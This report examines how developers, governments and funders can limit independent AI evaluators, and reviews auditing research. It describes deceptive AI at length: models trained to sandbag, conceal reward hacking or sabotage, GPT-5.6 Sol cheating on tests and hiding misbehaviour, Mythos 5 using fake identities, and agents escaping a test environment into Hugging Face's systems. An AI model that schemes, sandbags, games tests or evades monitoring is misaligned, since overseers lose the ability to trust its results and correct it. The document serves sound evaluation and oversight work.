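AI evaluators had a warning in June 2026 that a government order can cut off access to a model. Three days after Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, including those in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. The company suspended access for all its customers because complying selectively was too difficult, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The directive also covered Mythos 5, a related model with looser safeguards. The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, but Anthropic disagreed about how serious it was.

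ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) reports that cybersecurity executives asked the administration to lift the directive, arguing that it could help America's adversaries. Washington lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticised the unpredictability of these decisions. An evaluator cannot plan a month of tests on a model if it may suddenly lose access.

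On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only. It did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access, although comparable US bodies had it. Anthropic wrote that only "a set of US organisations" could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to other partners quickly. The Cabinet Office said, when asked, that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). Others in Britain feared that only the US government would end up reviewing the most advanced models (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*).

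Another possible explanation is that Anthropic was punishing the institute for reporting in July that Mythos 5 had used fake identities in a cybersecurity test. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) noted this sequence of events, but also that Anthropic had given no reason for the exclusion and had not linked it to the July findings. The timing alone does not prove retaliation, and later reports about the White House make an export policy the more likely cause. However, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer has punished an evaluator or someone else's policy has affected it. That uncertainty could make the next evaluator more careful about what it publishes, even if nobody intended this.

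On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked for new models to be held back from the UK AI Security Institute. Stan (2026) writes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

The stated reason was that the US wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before sharing the models with partners, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This is a serious reason, because a model that is good at finding software flaws will find them in American systems too, and whoever gets it first can start repairing them sooner. But the official who defended the request called it the policy for every new frontier model,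 and the British institute had tested OpenAI's Astra model only three weeks earlier. The official's account is consistent with that test if US authorities had already finished with Astra. Otherwise, the policy was newer or less consistent than the official suggested.

News reports also differ on how firm the request was. Most say the White House "asked", but Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, says it "ordered". A request may have felt much like an order to a company that had just been through the same government's June directive.

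On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that access returned after 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. By then Mythos 5.1 had been out for 40 days and the three models from 22 September for 19.

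The 17-day delay contained 11 full working days, more than half of the 20 in the EU's Code of Practice. If an evaluator has only a week before release, a delay of this length uses up all of it. The evaluator can still test the public model afterwards, but its findings come too late to affect the decision to release it.

American developers can again give the institute early access to their models without getting into trouble with the administration, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). They can still refuse, and only new legislation could give the institute a right to that access.

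Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer count on early access and should put more effort into other work, such as setting up standards and tools for private evaluators. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute was harsher, writing that any UK AI strategy that relies on the institute for more than two years is "unserious". That may be too pessimistic, since a minister's lobbying did reverse the decision in less than three weeks. But an overseer that needs a minister to negotiate its access with a foreign government depends on relations between the two governments, which may worsen for reasons unrelated to AI.

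### Access by goodwill and access by law

Goodwill has advantages. The British institute built its whole record of early testing without legal powers, and a developer that has invited a tester has some reason to help when the software doesn't work. A developer that answers a legal demand may hand over only what the law requires. But goodwill can end for any reason, and the evaluator has no one to appeal to.

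Testing by the US government under Executive Order 14409 is also voluntary on paper, with a window of up to 30 days before other trusted partners get a model. Whether a model qualifies depends on classified benchmarks, so outsiders cannot check the threshold. The order also gives no public criteria for trusted partners, as Mingyan Liu objects in the Federation of American Scientists article. An evaluator such as METR, or a foreign institute, therefore cannot tell whether it could become one.

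The 30 days can also leave other testers with no time before release. This happens if they must wait for US authorities to finish, the authorities use all 30 days, and the developer launches the model to the public on day 31.

Still, a developer has more to fear from refusing a government's voluntary request than a nonprofit's. Refusing METR risks some bad publicity, but the US government has recently taken one of the industry's main products off the market. The directive on Fable 5 came ten days after the White House published its voluntary order.

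The EU has chosen a legal right. The relevant rules of the AI Act have been enforceable since 2 August 2026, and they build on each other:

- Article 91 lets the European Commission demand the technical documents that a developer of a general-purpose model must keep, and any other information needed to check whether it has complied with the act.
- Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of member-state representatives, if the documents are not enough or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can demand access through an interface or by other technical means, including to source code, and can appoint outside experts for the work.
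- Article 93 covers the orders the Commission can give, from complying with a duty or reducing a serious risk to recalling the model.
- Article 101 provides for fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can incur one by refusing access to its model or by giving misleading information.

A developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million for refusing access, but it might still prefer the fine if it thought an evaluation would cost it more.

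The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, the step that Article 91 covers, on 24 August, three weeks after it gained these powers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. It is unclear whether the AI Office has yet used Article 92 to demand access to a model. It would not necessarily have done so by now, because one of the two grounds for an evaluation is that the answers to earlier questions were insufficient.

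The AI Office also has few people to use such access. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect. The British institute has far more technical staff but no right of access. The AI Office can hire outside experts, but many with the right experience work for evaluators that rely on the developers' goodwill.

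| | UK AI Security Institute | US government under Executive Order 14409 | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | The developer's consent | The developer's consent | Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act |
| Earliest access | Before release | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners | Probably when the model reaches the EU market |
| If the developer refuses | The institute can complain publicly | The government has other means of pressure, such as export controls | The Commission can impose a fine |
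| Who else can block access | The US government | Other parts of the US government | The US government, by forbidding the developer to comply |

As the row on earliest access shows, an evaluator that relies on a developer's goodwill can see a model sooner than one with a legal right to examine it. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The AI Office can ask how a company tested its model before release, but its right to examine the model probably starts when the model goes on sale in the EU. The British institute has often seen models earlier than that, although it has no legal right to see them.

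A developer may also be able to keep a model out of the AI Office's reach by not offering it in Europe. Mythos 5.1 went only to US organisations at first, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not have it in September. An attack using a model that isn't offered in Europe can still harm Europeans.

If Washington barred developers from showing a model to any foreign authority, a company with European customers would have to break either American or European law. Obeying the ban could cost it hundreds of millions of euros under the AI Act, which would give it a strong reason to ask Washington for an exemption. It would have no such reason under a purely voluntary arrangement. Access required by law can therefore withstand some pressure from a third party, but the ICC's experience suggests that this protection is unreliable. The court's prosecutor lost access to his e-mail even though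 the court has a treaty and more than a hundred member states behind it.

### Short windows and slow connections

A developer can also restrict an evaluation without refusing anything, by opening access on Thursday instead of Monday or setting a low limit on the number of queries. The external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week in 2025, so a three-day delay would have taken away roughly half of their time.

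Rate limits, which cap how much text an account can send and receive per minute, work together with the length of the window. Suppose an evaluator wants to see how well a model completes long software tasks. It has 150 tasks and wants six attempts at each, and an attempt uses two million tokens on average. That makes 900 attempts and 1.8 billion tokens. The time needed is

attempts × tokens per attempt / tokens allowed per minute.

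With a limit of 500,000 tokens per minute, the whole test takes 3,600 minutes, or two and a half days. With a limit of 100,000, it takes twelve and a half days. At the lower limit, an evaluator with five days can finish 360 attempts, or 40% of the test. If it also loses two of those days to a faulty login, it can finish 216, or 24%.

| Testing window | Limit per minute | Attempts the evaluator could finish |
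|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 500,000 tokens | 1,800 |
| 20 days | 100,000 tokens | 1,440 |
| 5 days | 100,000 tokens | 360 |
| 3 days | 100,000 tokens | 216 |

Five days with a fast connection allow more attempts than 20 days with a slow one. An evaluator's report that gives only the number of days can therefore make its access look greater or smaller than it was. The longer window does give the evaluator's staff more time to read the first results and change their plans, an advantage the table doesn't show.

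Developers often have innocent reasons for such limits. Chips are scarce, paying customers want to use them, and a launch date may depend on what a competitor does. As with the court closures in Manitoba, an innocent motive does not settle whether the evaluator is independent. An assessor can ask whether a rate limit stopped the evaluator from doing the planned work, and does not need to know why the developer set it.

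Delay is also harder to complain about than refusal. When Anthropic excluded the British institute, newspapers could report the exclusion as a single event. If the institute had instead received access on the last afternoon before release, officials could truthfully have said that it had tested the model. Evaluators can protect themselves a little by recording when they asked for access, when it started working, what limits applied and how much of the planned test they completed.

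### Free credits and fees

The 1.8 billion tokens in the example would cost $18,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million. An evaluator that ran such a test every month would spend $216,000 a year, a large expense for a small nonprofit, which is why free credits matter so much to evaluators. A leading developer could stop providing them with little effect on its own finances.

Credits usually expire or need renewal. A developer annoyed by a report can let them lapse, without cancelling anything, and blame a new budget. The evaluator may never learn whether the report played a part.

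METR's policy of accepting free tokens but no money from AI companies makes some sense. METR cannot pay salaries or rent with tokens, so a developer that withdraws them can stop METR's tests of its models but cannot close METR. Tokens also have no use outside the work, which makes them a poor bribe. But losing them could have the same effect on the evaluation of that developer's next model as losing a grant.

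Unlike METR, AVERI, the institute that promotes AI audits, has accepted donations from current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies. Brundage told Fortune that these donors would like to see more accountability. That is plausible, since people who work at a company may know best what it needs to fix. But an employee who owns shares in the company also has a financial interest in what an auditor finds.

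Courts have dealt with a cruder version of this problem. In Tumey v. Ohio (1927), the US Supreme Court considered a village mayor who tried people for alcohol offences and received a fee for his costs, $12 in Tumey's case, only if he convicted them. The court held that this denied the defendant a fair trial, without requiring proof that the money had influenced the mayor's decision.

A fixed fee for an AI evaluation is less troubling than the mayor's, because the evaluator gets it whatever the result. But if a developer can choose among five evaluators and tends to rehire those whose reports caused no trouble, repeat business works somewhat like a fee for a favourable verdict, even though it isn't written into any contract. An assessor should therefore ask what share of an evaluator's income comes from one developer and who at the developer decides whether to rehire the evaluator. A safety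 team, which wants to find problems, may choose differently from a marketing department.

The standard objection to having evaluators refuse all support from developers is that it would end much of the testing. This is largely right for unreleased models, even though refusal would be the simplest rule. Only the developer has the model, so access is itself a form of support, and there is often no public price yet that an evaluator could insist on paying. Evaluators that refused support would have to wait for the release, leaving early testing to the developer's own staff and a few governments.

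The reply is a much weaker defence of fees and open-ended gifts, because a developer can provide access and tokens while someone else pays the salaries. Liu suggests using research centres that the US government funds, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess advanced models. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not need developers' money. They would depend on the Defense Department instead, which is a drawback when the government wants a model to succeed. Publicly owned computers could also replace some of the developers' credits, at least for models whose weights an evaluator can obtain.

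### Running the check

The assessor can begin by asking, for each thing the overseer relies on, what would happen if it disappeared tomorrow. The answers for a hypothetical nonprofit evaluator might look like this.

| What it relies on | Who can stop it | Notice | How long work could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to an unreleased model | The developer, or a government that can give it orders | None | Not at all |
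| Free tokens for public models | The developer | Until the credits expire | Two months, by paying from savings |
| Salaries | Donors | One year | A further six months |
| Files in a commercial cloud | The cloud company, or its government | 30 days | Indefinitely, if there is a copy elsewhere |

The column on who can stop each item should include people who never deal with the evaluator, such as the Washington office behind the White House request. For a cloud company or a bank, the country whose laws it must obey matters more than where its data centre is. Staff nationality can also matter. As worded, the June directive would have required an evaluator in California to keep a Canadian colleague away from Fable 5.

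Next, the assessor should read the terms on ending access. A developer that may withdraw access "at any time for any reason" has more power than one that must give a reason from a short list, such as suspected theft of the model. The contract should also specify what happens to an evaluation already under way. Otherwise, a developer that dislikes the early results can end the work before there is anything to publish.

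An arrangement scores well if the overseer has enough money to keep going through a dispute and either a legal right to access or a fixed term that the developer cannot cut short at will. It is tolerable if the developer can end access only on stated grounds and with notice, and the evaluator is free to say so publicly when that happens. Access that depends only on goodwill scores poorly, even if it has lasted for years. The British institute's record with Anthropic was unbroken until September 2026, so an assessor relying on it that August would have rated the institute's access far too highly.

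## Measuring what limited access hides

An evaluator can keep its access for the whole testing period and still miss a dangerous ability if the developer allows only one way of looking for it. Outsiders often get only query access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The fourth check covers who can limit what the overseer examines. To judge how serious a limit is, an assessor needs some idea of how much an honest evaluator misses because of it.

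Nobody can count what evaluators have overlooked in real models, but researchers can hide something in a model and see which evaluators find it.

### A hidden objective and four teams

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means earning high scores through shortcuts that nobody intended to reward. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams who did not know the objective tried to identify it, and three succeeded. Goyal, Cen and Ho present the result as a matter of access in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). A team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the team that could only send queries did not.

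The team without the weights or training data had to get the answer from a model that its developers had trained not to reveal it. Access to the training data lets a team read what the model learned from, and access to the weights lets it study the model's internal activity without relying on its outputs.

The comparison covers only one model, and only one team worked without the weights and data, so that team's failure may partly reflect its members or their luck. The comparison also cannot separate the value of the weights from the value of the training data. The distinction matters because a developer could let an evaluator search the training data without exposing the weights.

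### Models that underperform on purpose

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could detect sandbagging, which is when a model conceals its abilities during a test. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the input contained a hidden trigger. The other three were harmless, but two of those had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might make them look suspicious. A blue team of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging.

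In its first 160 person-hours, the blue team could read transcripts, vary the prompts and measure the models' internal activity, but could not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly, and named Cedar, one of the sandbaggers, as the only model fit for deployment. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a smaller, weaker model, so its mistakes looked unintentional. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list, Cedar answered 8 without the trigger and 11, the correct answer, with it.

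The blue team then got 80 more person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models (train them a little further on examples it chose). Fine-tuning Cedar on a single correct demonstration raised its scores so much that the team identified it as a sandbagger. Overall, though, the team classified only two of the five models correctly, which is worse than guessing. It ran out of time to fine-tune Oak, the other sandbagger, on the hacking task where Oak underperformed.

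When the researchers analysed the models afterwards, one demonstration restored the full abilities of both sandbaggers. It sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too, so an evaluator could mistake a model that had learned from the demonstration for a sandbagger. Access to the models' internals had also helped less than it could have, because the team did not trust a measurement of internal activity that correctly flagged one sandbagger but falsely flagged other models.

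The red team had deliberately trained its models to fool evaluators, and a model that learned to sandbag by accident might be easier to catch.

### When deeper access did not help

People can play such a game only once per set of models, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human players with an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses per attempt.

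| Tools the agent had | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus having the model continue raw text | Black-box, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus having the model write the user's next message | Black-box, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus writing the start of the model's answer for it | Black-box, with a helper model | 51.6% |
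| Chat, plus pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The three best sets of tools were all black-box. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models that was relatively easy to audit, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on the models trained hardest against confessing.

The agent often failed to use what the white-box tools gave it. Models that the researchers had pushed towards honesty tended to report faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. When the agent examined a model that secretly wrote code to pass tests without solving the problem, a white-box tool picked up internal activity related to programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding.

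AuditBench is good evidence that deeper access does little for someone who cannot interpret what it reveals. It is weaker evidence against giving such access to human specialists, who may be better than the agent at following up a clue. The agent also could not fine-tune the models or read their training data, which other researchers had found useful. The black-box tools that did so well require the user to be able to write the beginning of the model's answer, which a normal chat window does not allow. A developer could fairly cite these results against a demand for access to internal activity, but they do not show that an ordinary customer account is enough.

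Sometimes an evaluation lacks a person with time to read the test conversations. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind test at Anthropic with two harmless models and three that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company's work. An automated agent produced about 2,100 conversations per run of the audit, and a human auditor who read some of the most worrying ones classified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because the evidence about the other two got lost among thousands of conversations. Anthropic's earlier *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an automated agent found seven of ten implanted behaviours.

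The saboteurs in this test did little to hide. One mentioned a "hidden goal to sabotage Anthropic" in its written reasoning. The auditor also does similar work for Anthropic before real releases, so an outsider might have needed longer.

### What changing a model reveals

An evaluator who can only write prompts learns how the model behaves on the prompts someone tried. There are far more possible 20-token strings than particles in the known universe, so the worst behaviour an evaluator finds is a lower bound on the worst the model could do.

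In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured how much limited access can hide. They took 65 versions of a small Llama model from which various methods had supposedly removed hazardous biology knowledge, and tried to recover that knowledge. Five of their techniques changed only the input, and six changed the model itself, by fine-tuning it or disturbing its internal activity.

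Before the removal, the model answered 70% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. After the most successful removal method, it answered 26% correctly, roughly what guessing would give. The best input technique raised this to 28%, while the best technique that changed the model raised it to 66%. An evaluator who could only prompt the model would have concluded that the knowledge was almost gone, when the model still had most of it.

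The other versions followed the same pattern. The better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best input technique on 64 of the 65 models. The UK's AI Security Institute also contributed an attack that it kept secret from most of the team, and fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 of the 65. None of the fine-tuning used more than 128 examples.

All of these models came from one small original, and larger ones may respond differently. Fine-tuning can also overstate the danger of a model that users can only send prompts to. Che and colleagues present fine-tuning results as a cautious estimate of what future prompts might bring out. Their predictions of a model's worst behaviour improved modestly when they used results from changing the model as well as from ordinary prompting, with the correlation rising from 0.77 to 0.83.

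### Trading depth for more queries

Goyal and colleagues tested whether a developer that refuses to show a model's internals could make up for this by allowing more queries. In three simulated audits, they varied the depth of access, the number of queries and the size of the neural network that the auditor trained to carry out the audit.

Making more queries worked well for measuring whether a simple model treated two groups of people differently. The difference is an average over the model's outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from the outputs alone. Access to the model's internals reduced the error only slightly.

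In the second audit, the auditor tried to detect whether a developer was answering a query with the model's response to a different input, a manipulation similar to model substitution. An auditor that saw only the model's final yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance, however many queries it made. Detection improved when the auditor could see more of the model's inner workings, because it is harder to fake an answer consistently throughout them.

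The third audit tried to detect lies by four large language models. Goyal and colleagues scored the detector by how often it rated a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 3,000 transcripts but no view of the models' internal layers, the average score was 0.90. With only 100 transcripts and one internal layer, it was 0.92, and with 3,000 transcripts and one layer, it was 0.98. Adding more layers barely improved the score.

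These scores were for the kind of lie the detector was trained on. On other kinds, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 even with full access, and for some, more depth made the detector worse. A detector that does well in a developer's demonstration may therefore miss the kind of lie an evaluator most wants to find.

Charnock and colleagues argue that different aspects of access do not appear to be substitutes, because documents about a model, for example, will not easily reveal a hidden trigger inside it. The experiments by Goyal and colleagues suggest that whether one aspect can substitute for another depends on what the evaluator wants to find out. An offer of ten times as many queries is good for an evaluator measuring discrimination but poor for one who suspects that the developer is falsifying the answers.

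### Three access levels and the EU Code

The proposal by Charnock and colleagues for interpreting "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice sets out levels that combine model access, information and time. Each level includes what the previous one provides.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
| Model access | Queries, the model's written reasoning, versions without refusal training, and control over safety filters | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, output probabilities, and the filters' responses | All internal activity, fine-tuning with the evaluator's own training objective, and the filters themselves |
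| Information | The model's standing instructions, topics in the training data, safety measures, and the developer's assertions about its own tests | The methods behind those tests, and the settings users will get | The detailed contents of the training data, and full internal reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

Even AL1 is demanding. The evaluators who had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not have enough time to meet it, whatever other access they received. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no developer that had given outsiders more than 20 business days, and of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model. They considered AL2 clearly achievable. They also warned that following "best practice" may not be enough to comply with the Code, but accepted that others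 may read the Code differently.

The experiments support increasing access from AL1 to AL2 more strongly than from AL2 to AL3. The fine-tuning that exposed Cedar and brought back the biology knowledge needs only AL2, and AuditBench found little general benefit from AL3 tools that read or steer internal activity. The main evidence for AL3 is the hidden-objective experiment, in which a successful team had the training data as well as the weights.

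An evaluator at AL1 also has to trust the developer's account of its internal tests, because the evaluator sees claims about the results but not the methods or data behind them.

### The case for white-box access

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, bases its argument on evaluation awareness, the ability of some models to recognise a test and behave better during it. Models sometimes mention in their written reasoning that they may be in a test. When Apollo Research, in a project with OpenAI, removed such remarks from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator can do this experiment only if it can edit the model's reasoning.

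When Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Mythos Preview model, it found signs of unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model put into words. Such readings of internal activity can be wrong, as the sandbagging game showed, but they suggest that relying on written reasoning alone undercounts this awareness.

Apollo Research wants evaluators to have access to at least the model's written reasoning and internal activity, versions with fewer safeguards, and the ability to fine-tune the model. If a developer has a way to make its model less aware of being tested, outside evaluators should get an equivalent. More generally, they should get every kind of access the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that they don't need it.

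Apollo Research sells evaluations, so it would benefit from these rules. But the demand for equal access is hard to dismiss as self-interest, because a developer that relied on a method in its own safety tests has already treated that method as useful.

A developer can object that its staff must set up secure access and supervise the evaluators, and that longer testing may delay a release. Charnock and colleagues describe both problems and think a single contact person and agreed standards can reduce the staff's work. Deeper access also brings security risks, which need their own safeguards.

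The developer can also object that results from fine-tuning are irrelevant if customers can only send prompts. This is a reasonable objection to treating a fine-tuned model's score as the risk from ordinary use. It is much weaker if the model's weights are public or might leak, or if customers can fine-tune the model themselves. It does not apply to tests for evaluation awareness, where the evaluator wants to know how the unchanged model will behave after release.

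OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) came out nine days after Apollo Research's article and does not argue against white-box access. OpenAI says that it shares written reasoning "where they are needed" to assess deception, sandbagging or evaluation awareness, which leaves open who decides when they are needed. Most of the playbook's advice concerns tools and budgets. In a hacking test by the UK's AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the end. OpenAI recommends calling such a result a lower limit. Results from an evaluator that wanted to fine-tune a model but was not allowed to would also be lower limits.

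### What 300 queries can show

Suppose a developer permits 300 queries on a dangerous topic, and the model refuses every one. The evaluator can report that it found no failures, but the model may still fail sometimes.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent queries is (1 − p)^300. To find the highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence, the evaluator sets this chance to 5%:

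(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.00994.

The true rate could therefore be about 1%. A shortcut is to divide three by the number of queries, which gives 0.1% for 3,000 queries.

| Queries, none with a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures this rate would cause in a million requests | Chance of seeing no failures if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 | 90% |
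| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 74% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | Almost zero |

If the developer's own safety policy requires a failure rate below 0.1%, an evaluator limited to 300 queries cannot confirm that the model meets it, even if it sees no failures. By setting that limit, the developer ruled out confirmation before testing began. A single failure would leave rates of up to about 1.6% plausible.

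The calculation also assumes that the queries resemble the requests the model will get from users, and that each is a separate piece of evidence. If the evaluator wrote 30 questions and sent ten slight variations of each, it has much less evidence than 300 separate queries would provide. If the model recognised the test, the 1% applies only to its behaviour in tests, and sending another 2,700 queries of the same kind would not change that.

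An evaluator with access to a model's output probabilities can reach a firm result from fewer samples, so a developer short of computing capacity could offer this deeper access instead of a higher query limit.

An evaluator can protect itself by working out how many queries its intended claim requires and asking for them before it signs the contract. To claim that failures are rarer than one in 1,000, it needs about 3,000 queries without a failure. If the developer allows only 300 and none fails, the evaluator should report a failure rate "below about 1% on prompts of this kind" instead of "no failures found".

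### Taking the developer's word

Evaluators cannot answer some questions by querying a model. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, for example, proposes analysing whether AI agents inside a company could do serious harm without being caught. The evidence is in the company's logs and monitoring systems, and an evaluator who cannot inspect them has to ask the company.

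When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it received the company's attestation about its internal results and answers to an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), these answers increased its confidence that its measurements were not misleading. METR's Lucas Sato later said that the published report left out some details of the checklist and its specific wording, but that the omissions did not affect the conclusions. Readers therefore had to trust OpenAI's answers without knowing exactly what METR had asked.

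In June 2026, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol with better access, including the model's unedited reasoning and a "railfree" version (METR, 2026). It tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider either number a robust measurement.

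METR still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It based this on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but OpenAI supplied an important part of the evidence after METR's own test had failed to settle the question.

| METR's conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol | Who supplied the evidence |
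|---|---|
| The model cheats more than any public model METR had tested in the same way | METR's own tests |
| Its abilities are not significantly beyond the state of the art | OpenAI's benchmark scores, and the long-term trend |
| It sometimes conceals misbehaviour | METR's observations, and incidents that OpenAI reported |
| OpenAI would probably also notice more serious misalignment | Largely OpenAI's reports of what its monitoring had caught |

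The last conclusion depends most on OpenAI. METR found it reassuring that the company had detected and reported bad behaviour, but said it might worry more if future models showed much less of it, because those models might have learned to evade the monitoring. METR called this "impossible to validate" in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation, since validation would require deep access to internal systems. Without that access, an evaluator would see the same clean record whether a model was safe or had learned to hide its bad behaviour.

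Even an inquiry at the developer's offices can be narrow. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three METR researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the inquiry covered seven questions agreed in advance and that the researchers could not query the main model involved.

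A developer's statement still has some value if the developer has much to lose by lying. Under the AI Act, a company that gives the European Commission misleading information risks a large fine. Giving a private evaluator a misleading answer on a questionnaire carries less legal risk, so an assessor should give such answers less weight unless the evaluator can check some of them. For example, the evaluator might wait until the developer has committed to ten benchmark scores, then choose three and ask for the raw results behind them.

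An assessor can run the fourth check by asking what access each conclusion in the evaluator's report would have needed. The arrangement scores well if the evaluator chose its methods and got the access they required. It is tolerable if the developer set limits but the evaluator narrowed its conclusions to match and identified every statement it had to take on trust. It scores poorly if the main finding depends on a statement from the developer that nobody outside the developer could check, even if the evaluator was free to test everything else.

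## Checking who controls the tools and the release of results

The fifth check covers who controls the overseer's tools and who controls the release of its results. Even with full access and plenty of time, an overseer can get a wrong result because its software didn't show it all the evidence. And even when it gets the right result, someone else may decide whether to release it.

### The fault in the English courts' software

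HM Courts & Tribunals Service, an agency of the Ministry of Justice, runs many of the courts in England and Wales, as well as tribunals across the UK. It also runs the software that holds their case files. In August 2025, BBC News' *Courts service 'covered up' IT bug that caused evidence to go missing* described a leaked internal report about a fault in this software. The fault sometimes made medical records, contact details and other evidence invisible in the files that courts used. It probably affected the tribunal for benefit and child support appeals most.

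The report came out of a whistleblower's complaint. A senior IT specialist from the Prison Service led the investigation, which interviewed 15 witnesses and reported inside the agency in November 2024. It found that:

- Senior technical staff had given warnings from 2019 onwards, but the agency took several years to react.
- Managers had not told judges or lawyers, because they thought that doing so was "more likely to cause more harm than good".
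- Nobody knew how much data the fault had corrupted, or whether it had changed the outcome of any case, because the agency had never investigated fully.

The agency had made a smaller check of its own. A briefing for its chief executive in March 2024 shows staff first rated the risk to proceedings as high and thought an effect on outcomes was "very likely". A team then looked at some of the tribunal's cases from the previous three months, although the fault had probably existed for years. The team flagged 609, examined 109 of them and found one with a "potentially significant impact". The agency then decided that the risk was low and that no further checks were needed.

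After the leak, the agency said its investigation had found no evidence that any outcome was affected. It told the Law Gazette that only a small number of documents had been inaccessible and that other copies existed in the bundles the parties give the court. Pink Tape's *Court Service Cover Up* (2025), a post on a family barrister's blog, accepted that a hearing would usually expose a missing document, but said the risk was greater in urgent hearings and when people have no lawyer.

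The agency's answer has a weakness in benefit appeals. The body that made the original decision, often the Department for Work and Pensions, prepares the bundle, and the appellant can add to it. If the software hides a doctor's letter that the appellant uploaded, the judge's other source is a file the opposing side prepared.

The government later widened the checks. Sarah Sackman, a justice minister, told Parliament in *HM Courts and Tribunals Service* (2025) that the agency had applied the final fix in January 2025 and that ministers wanted stronger rules on telling users about faults. She declined to publish the leaked report. A month later, in *Social Security and Child Support Tribunal* (2025), she said that the agency was analysing about 700,000 cases. In a first sample of 455 potentially affected cases, a judge had confirmed that one missing document could have changed the outcome.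 The agency offered the parties a chance to ask for a new hearing.

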